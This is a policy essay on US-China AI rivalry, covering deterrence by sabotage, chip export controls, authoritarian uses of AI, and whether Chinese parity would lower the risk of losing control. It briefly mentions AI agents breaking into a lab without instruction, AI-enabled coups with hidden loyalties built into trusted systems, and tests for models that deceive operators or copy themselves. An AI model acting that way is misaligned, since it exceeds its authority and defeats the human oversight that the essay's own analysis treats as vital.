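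If MAIM worked, it would also reduce the danger of losing control, because nobody would build superintelligence in a hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both countries down. But it warns that deterrence could become unstable if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, leaving governments with only missiles to threaten with.

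The arrangement depends on each country knowing how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. America might also see China stockpiling chips to expand its cloud services and wrongly conclude that China was about to build superintelligence.

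Even a careful government could often be wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is about to build superintelligence. Intelligence services raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it is, and in 10% of the years when it isn't. About five in six of their alarms would then be false. If the rival were closer to the frontier, so that the chance was 10%, half the alarms would still be false. But a government would have more reason to believe each alarm and less time to check it, so it would be more likely to attack.

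A government that threatens to sabotage "dangerous" projects must also tell its rival which projects count as dangerous. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably prevent progress. Wrecking a data centre does not erase what researchers have learned, or copies of a model stored elsewhere. If sabotage would delay a project by only a few months, the rival might carry on and accept the damage.

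A narrow gap would make even that delay more valuable. An attack that delayed America by three months would put China in front if China were two months behind, but not if it were nine months behind. Either government could then use sabotage to win the race and claim to be preventing a catastrophe, and the other would have no good way to tell whether that was true.

AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as lax and says that Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. China may therefore already be able to threaten American projects, even while it is behind. As China caught up, America would have more need to know what was happening inside Chinese laboratories, which it has the most difficulty observing.

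AI agents add a risk that was absent under the nuclear doctrine. If American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without being told to, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for sabotage. The new incident channel would help only if Beijing believed Washington's account.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by repeating that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only try to make it safer. This is a strong point, but it supports better communication more than preparing attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing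 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want America to concentrate on withstanding shocks and avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes. Their approach depends less on knowing exactly how advanced China is, so it should suffer less if the gap narrows.

### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

If people keep control of AI, it matters which people have it. The case against Chinese leadership begins with how the Communist Party already uses technology. In Xinjiang, the authorities have combined cameras, checkpoints and phone inspections with police databases to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation, and have detained very large numbers of them. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office said that their treatment might amount to crimes against humanity.

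Surveillance on this scale still needs many people to watch, search and arrest. In a passage quoted in *China Derangement Syndrome*, Dario Amodei argues that this limits today's autocracies, because people sometimes refuse to carry out cruel orders. AI could remove that limit, because it would not necessarily refuse such orders.

Two historical cases give his argument some support. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. A government with obedient AI soldiers and police would not face this kind of refusal.

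AI could also make one-party rule permanent. Dictators die, and their successors often change course. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his closest allies were in prison a month later, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was turning China towards a market economy. If Xi or a later leader had AI systems that followed his instructions and could run the police, the army and the economy, his policies might continue after his death. The party's power to stop a dangerous AI would be valuable, but it would also help the party stop anyone who wanted AI to serve someone else.

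A permanent government would leave less room for moral change. Most people now reject slavery and accept that women should vote, partly because earlier critics could argue for unpopular views and eventually win. People today are probably making moral mistakes they cannot yet see, perhaps about how to treat animals or any future conscious machines. Such mistakes would be harder to correct under a party that decides which opinions people may publish. If the mistakes spread with humanity to other planets, the loss could be far larger than the suffering the party causes today.

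Life would not necessarily be miserable for most people. A party that knew nobody could overthrow it might tolerate more criticism, and advanced AI might help it avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a famine. But authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control just because they felt secure, and the freedom to criticise would be worth less if criticism couldn't change anything.

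The danger comes from China's political system, not Chinese culture. Taiwan was also under one-party rule, with martial law until 1987. It then became a democracy, and in 2019 it was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Taiwan's rulers gave up their monopoly on power while protesters could still put pressure on them, and they might never have had to if they'd had AI that could suppress any opposition.

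### Whether American dominance would be better

An American president could use the same technology. In a note to his chapter, Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company takes power. The plotter might build AI workers loyal to one person, or hide that loyalty inside systems that everyone else trusts. With enough of them in the army and government, the plotter would no longer need generals or civil servants to cooperate.

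American democracy has also depended on people refusing to do what a president asked. On 2 January 2021, Trump asked Georgia's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger declined, and four days later Vice-President Mike Pence declined to reject other states' results. If AI systems that obeyed the president had held those jobs, the outcome could have been different.

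An American leader who wanted permanent power, however, would have to get past elections, courts, state governments and a free press. China's leader has already removed most comparable obstacles, including the two-term limit on the presidency, which the legislature abolished in 2018. Permanent dictatorship therefore seems more likely under Chinese leadership, but the American risk is not zero, and it would grow if fear of China persuaded Americans to put all their most powerful AI under one office.

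Foreigners may care more about how each country behaves abroad. *China Derangement Syndrome* argues that China is much less interested than America in converting the rest of the world. China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while America has more than 700 bases and dozens of treaty allies. The essay quotes Henry Kissinger's view that American exceptionalism is missionary while China "does not proselytize". If this is right, a dominant China might secure its own rule and its borders but leave distant countries alone.

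The essay overstates China's restraint. It says that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means, but under Mao, China armed and trained communist rebels in Burma and supported others elsewhere in South-East Asia. The essay also gives a good argument against its own position, which is that a European in 1895 might have dismissed American power because America had a small army and rarely left its own continent, and would soon have been wrong. One reader went further and argued that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world, because doing so would take almost no effort or resources. That is too confident, but countries that hold back while conquest is difficult may not do so once it becomes easy.

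People who distrust both governments may prefer that neither dominates. If China and America were close to parity, each could stop the other from imposing its will on the world, and smaller countries could bargain with both, as Egypt and India did when they took aid from each side during the Cold War. This is the strongest reason to welcome China narrowing the gap with America, or drawing level, while still opposing China taking the lead.

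Such a balance would do little for people inside either country. Despite American power, Soviet citizens remained under one-party rule for more than four decades of the Cold War, and a Chinese government with loyal AI might be harder to change than the Soviet one was. Small countries did not always benefit from the Cold War either, since the superpowers fought many of their battles in places such as Angola and Afghanistan. The balance also might not last if one country made a breakthrough.

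### When it matters who leads

How much all this matters depends on how likely people are to keep control of AI. Suppose that losing control is worth 0 and the best possible future 100, and that an observer thinks a future with controlled AI would be worth 80 on average if America led and 50 if China led. These values are invented and allow for some chance of dictatorship in both cases. If the risk of losing control is the same whoever leads, the results are as follows.

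| Risk of losing control | America leads | China leads | Difference | Risk at which a Chinese lead would be just as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 45 | 27 | None (even 0% gives only 50) |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | 15 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 5 | 3 | 84% |

Who leads matters nine times as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 90%. At 10%, a Chinese lead would be worse even if it eliminated the risk. At 90%, lowering the risk by slightly more than six percentage points would be enough to make a Chinese lead better.

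The values also matter. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as losing control, and that Chinese leadership would certainly produce one, would put China's figure at 0, and no gain in safety could make up for that. Someone who expects American leaders to entrench themselves as thoroughly as Chinese leaders would might give both countries 50 and would prefer whichever was safer.

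China can also rise without taking the lead. Suppose that closing the gap raises China's chance of eventually leading from 10% to 30%. The average value of a future with controlled AI then falls from 77 to 71. If the risk of losing control is 10%, China's rise would have to cut it to about 2.4% to make up for that, which is a demanding requirement. If the risk is 90%, a cut to about 89.2% would be enough, and almost any real improvement in safety would achieve that. If China's rise made AI less safe, the outcome would be worse in both cases.

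The risk of war makes the requirement stricter. If the narrower gap also added a 5% chance of a war as bad as losing control, even eliminating a 10% risk of losing control would not be enough, but a 90% risk would only have to fall to about 88.6%.

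## Whether anyone could or should promote China's rise for this reason

Someone who concluded that a stronger China would make AI safer would still need a way to strengthen China. Foreign governments and companies could sell it chips, rent it compute, influence where researchers work, publish methods it can copy, or invest in its developers. But an effort that takes ten years would be useless if transformative AI arrives in three.

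### What could move the balance

Chip sales are the most powerful of these levers, and the American president largely controls them. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. About five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales and let a manufacturer send China up to half as many chips of a given type as it had shipped to American customers. The law did not require public comment first, so a president can open or close this trade quickly.

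Scott Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. By that estimate, China would gain roughly four to seven months each time it doubled its compute relative to America's. But although Washington can keep American chips out of China, it can't make China accept them. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, and ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that the chip's sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's second-quarter data-centre revenue.

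American policy also changes too often to support a long plan. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, describe guidance from 31 May that exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies even outside China. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in the week of the November rule on rented compute that America might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. The Associated Press reports that Senate bills would also let Congress review licences for advanced chips. Any of these policies can be reversed, but that would not bring back chips already in Chinese data centres.

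Rented compute is easier to withdraw, because the owner can cut off a customer. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. On Alexander's scale, losing all the rented compute would put China one and a half to three months further behind, and losing the smuggled chips as well would make that three to six months. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that, before the November rule, the think tank expected the rented share to reach a third by the end of 2027.

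Washington may have had reasons to leave this trade alone for so long. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that doing so let officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American suppliers and allowed Washington to threaten restrictions later. Officials probably saw little, since cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers (CNAS, 2026). The government's legal power to restrict the trade is also incomplete. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government regulate remote access as it does exports, but Wise (2026) notes that the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

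A government that wanted to help China but keep some influence over the result could rent it compute on condition that Chinese developers let outsiders test their models. It could end the contract if they refused, but the developers would keep any model they had already trained.

Governments take much longer to influence where researchers work, and the effects can last for decades. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme. Visas are an awkward tool for strengthening China. Admitting Chinese researchers mostly helps American developers, so someone who wanted to help China would have to keep them out or drive them home. Access to chips may influence where researchers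 choose to work more than visas do. An investor in Shanghai warned in Mint that engineers without compute might leave China.

Open publication is the only way a single company could promote China's rise on its own. If an American developer released the weights of its best model, Chinese companies could have it the same day, but so could everyone else, and nobody could recall it. Publishing research or weaker models would have a smaller effect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute needed to use AI in factories, which then produce data for improving it. China could therefore become richer and gain industrial strength even if chip controls held back its largest training runs, but this would not give Beijing access to the most advanced AI.

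Foreign investment could keep some Chinese laboratories in business. Mint says that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. But US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in advanced Chinese AI since January 2025, and the laboratories can't use investors' money to buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. A company keeps whatever it bought with an investor's money, even if the investor later sells the stake.

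If transformative AI arrives within a few years, only chips, compute and published weights could make much difference to China's rise. Governments and a few large companies control all three, so a charity or a group of worried researchers could do little except lobby.

### The dispute over chip controls

Supporters of the controls say the controls buy time, and Chinese companies' reactions to the November rule support that claim. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen says the rule and American defences against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Executives have an incentive to blame Washington for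 delays, but American chips are hard to replace. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a kind of fast memory that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable.

Critics reply that the controls are helping to build a separate Chinese chip industry. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, says in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Figures from sources with less at stake also suggest that Chinese chipmakers are gaining share. According to Mint, Huawei's share of China's AI processors doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS thinks Chinese manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of these processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the shift to Chinese chips would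 become "irreversible".

These percentages are shares of the market, not amounts of compute. A country that can't import chips will get nearly all its chips at home, even if it makes few. Huawei's Eric Xu says his company now outsells Nvidia in China, but admits it can't meet Chinese demand. China was also seeking independence in chips before the controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before they began.

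According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have loosened the controls on H200 sales partly to slow China's push for independence. Beijing kept steering companies towards Chinese chips anyway. This suggests that lifting the controls now would not undo their effect, though it can't show what China would have done if Washington had never imposed them.

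It is harder to show that the controls intensify the race. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America was about to expire. A trade fight could ruin talks on AI, but it does not speed up Chinese laboratories, and having less compute slows them down.

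The controls may also have changed what Chinese companies compete at. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was competing in several AI races, including in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, partly because it was short of compute. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that the new rule had hardly affected businesses that build applications. The controls therefore slow the largest training runs most, which are where a loss of control is most likely to begin.

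Both sides could be right, depending on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the controls could give American developers a few extra months for testing, if they used the time that way. If it arrives in 2035, America may face a Chinese industry that it can no longer threaten to cut off and that inspectors would find harder to monitor. Selling chips would shorten the American lead now to keep China dependent on American suppliers later, but Beijing has shown that it doesn't want to be dependent.

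### When parity would be worth the risk

In the race-or-pause game with the lowest risks, the risk is 5% under a large American lead. At parity it is 10%, or zero if the two countries reach an agreement that holds. Parity is therefore safer only if the chance of such an agreement is above 50%. If America used its lead to work on safety and cut its risk to 3%, that chance would have to be above 70%.

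This calculation leaves out a good deal. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption, using invented figures.

| Assumption | Risk with an American lead | Risk at parity | Chance of agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | 5% | 10% × (1 − a) | 50% |
| America spends its lead on safety | 3% | 10% × (1 − a) | 70% |
| A leading America has a 20% chance of making an agreement too | 4% | 10% × (1 − a) | 60% |
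| Parity adds a 1% chance of an equally bad war | 5% | 10% × (1 − a) + 1% | 60% |
| Secret cheating leaves a 2% risk under an agreement | 5% | 10% × (1 − a) + 2% × a | 63% |
| American companies race one another even without China | 8% | 10% × (1 − a) | 20% |
| Chinese caution makes a race less dangerous | 5% | 8% × (1 − a) | 38% |

The strongest reason to favour parity is competition among American companies. If they would take nearly as much risk without a Chinese rival, China's catching up adds little danger, and even a modest chance of an agreement is worth having. The risks of war and of cheating on an agreement are reasons to favour an American lead, as is the possibility that China overtakes America and China's rulers entrench themselves.

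The calculation also covers only the lowest risks in the game. At the middle risks, a dominant America would pause on its own, so parity could only make things worse. If governments underestimated the danger, they might still race when the true risks were 20% and 40%. The required chance of agreement would remain 50%, because it depends only on the ratio between the two risks, but a mistake about that chance would do four times as much harm.

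A larger omission is the added risk on the way to parity. China is six to nine months behind on the hardest work, so more chips would first make it a closer second, and in the game the risk doubles well before the countries are level. Suppose promoting China's rise has a 50% chance of producing parity, where an agreement is 60% likely, and a 50% chance of leaving China a close second, where an agreement is 20% likely. The risk is then 4% at parity and 8% if China stalls. The average is 6%, which is higher than the risk if America stays ahead.

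Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that parity alone would make a verified pause more likely than not. The two governments agreed to talk and set up an incident channel, but neither accepted any limit on development, so an estimate well below 50% seems reasonable. Promoting China's rise would then be a good bet only if American companies would be almost as reckless without a Chinese rival, or if Chinese caution would greatly reduce the risk.

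### Uncertainty, backlash and the people who would pay

Since some effects of China's rise would make AI safer and others would make it more dangerous, a person who promoted it could easily increase the danger. Suppose there is a 55% chance that promoting it lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and a 45% chance that it raises the risk by two. On average, the risk falls by 0.2 points, and a one-in-500 chance of causing a war as bad as that catastrophe would cancel the gain.

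The best reply is that people who do nothing also take a side, because American policy already holds China back, and supporters of chip controls can't be sure that the controls make AI safer either. This is correct, and a reason to examine the controls more sceptically. But doubt about one policy is a poor reason to adopt an equally doubtful policy with the opposite aim. Doubt is a better reason to prefer policies that governments can reverse, so it counts most heavily against releasing model weights, which can't be undone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers each judge whether a release would do good, and any of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic one.

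A campaign for China's rise could also discredit people who want safer AI. Trump has already called fears of an AI catastrophe a conspiracy to help China, and such a campaign would give him real evidence. Safety advocates have public support to lose, because most voters in the April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if America lost its lead. The campaign could harm Chinese scientists in America even more. The Justice Department ran a program called the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. Under it, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding links to China, and dropped the case a year after his arrest.

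A defender could answer that opponents will make the accusation anyway, and that researchers shouldn't suppress a conclusion because it is unpopular. This is a good defence of studying the question openly, but a weaker one of campaigning for China's rise, because a campaign would destroy the trust it needs to succeed. Promoting China's rise in secret would be worse, since it would mean deceiving colleagues and perhaps breaking export laws.

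The most serious moral objection is that China's rise could harm people who already live under Chinese pressure. Taiwan's 23 million people could lose their democracy if China became strong enough to take the island. In December 2025 a Hong Kong court convicted Jimmy Lai, who had published a pro-democracy newspaper, under a national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. Compute that helps a Chinese laboratory catch up can also help the police in Xinjiang or the army units that plan for a war over Taiwan.

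The reply is that an AI catastrophe could kill all these people too. If it killed everyone, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, more than three times the population of Taiwan. This would be a powerful argument for promoting China's rise if we knew that it would lower the risk that much, but there is no good evidence that it would lower the risk at all. The harm to people under Chinese pressure is much more predictable than the benefit, and they have not agreed to bear it.

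### Getting the benefits without shifting the balance

Parity appeals to people worried about AI mainly because it might produce an agreement, but an agreement would also help if America stayed ahead. In the game, a 20% chance of an agreement under an American lead does as much good as a 60% chance at parity. Unlike other measures, though, parity can put pressure on a leader that doesn't want to stop. Where the leader's unwillingness is the obstacle, better technology and more contact between researchers will not be enough.

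Verification technology is the most promising alternative, because it would make an agreement safer whichever country led. Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed a way to track its chips' location, which will make smuggling harder. Similar technology could help inspectors count chips under an agreement. But Beijing would not trust a system that reported to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Engineers would need to design a version that both governments could examine.

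Shared tests could start sooner. If Washington thinks the danger is small and Beijing thinks it is large, running the same tests would give them common evidence to argue about. They could begin by testing whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves, since these tests reveal less about how to build a better weapon than hacking tests do. British and American officials could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released its weights. But the models that matter most for loss of control are unreleased, and testing them would require their developers' cooperation.

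Safety research in China would help if a Chinese system became dangerous, and could give Chinese officials advice from experts they trust. But foreign money could backfire. Since 2017, foreign non-profits working in mainland China have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, and a large Western grant could look like an attempt to influence national policy. It would be safer to publish useful methods, translate research in both directions and demonstrate misalignment in models that Chinese researchers can run themselves. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, made chatbots useful enough to sell. Supporters should therefore favour projects such as detecting deception over ones that mainly make models more obedient and easier to market.

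Talking about a race in less hostile terms would have almost no downside. A sentence such as "China is racing to AGI" lumps together the different aims of DeepSeek, a city government that wants more factories and a party leadership that fears losing control. Naming the specific company or ministry would make such claims easier to check and give officials in Beijing fewer reasons to believe that all of America is trying to defeat them. Writers should still report real threats, and a change of tone is unlikely to change the behavior of a government that wants to win. But a false belief that the other country is racing can be enough to start a race, and more precise language makes that mistake less likely.
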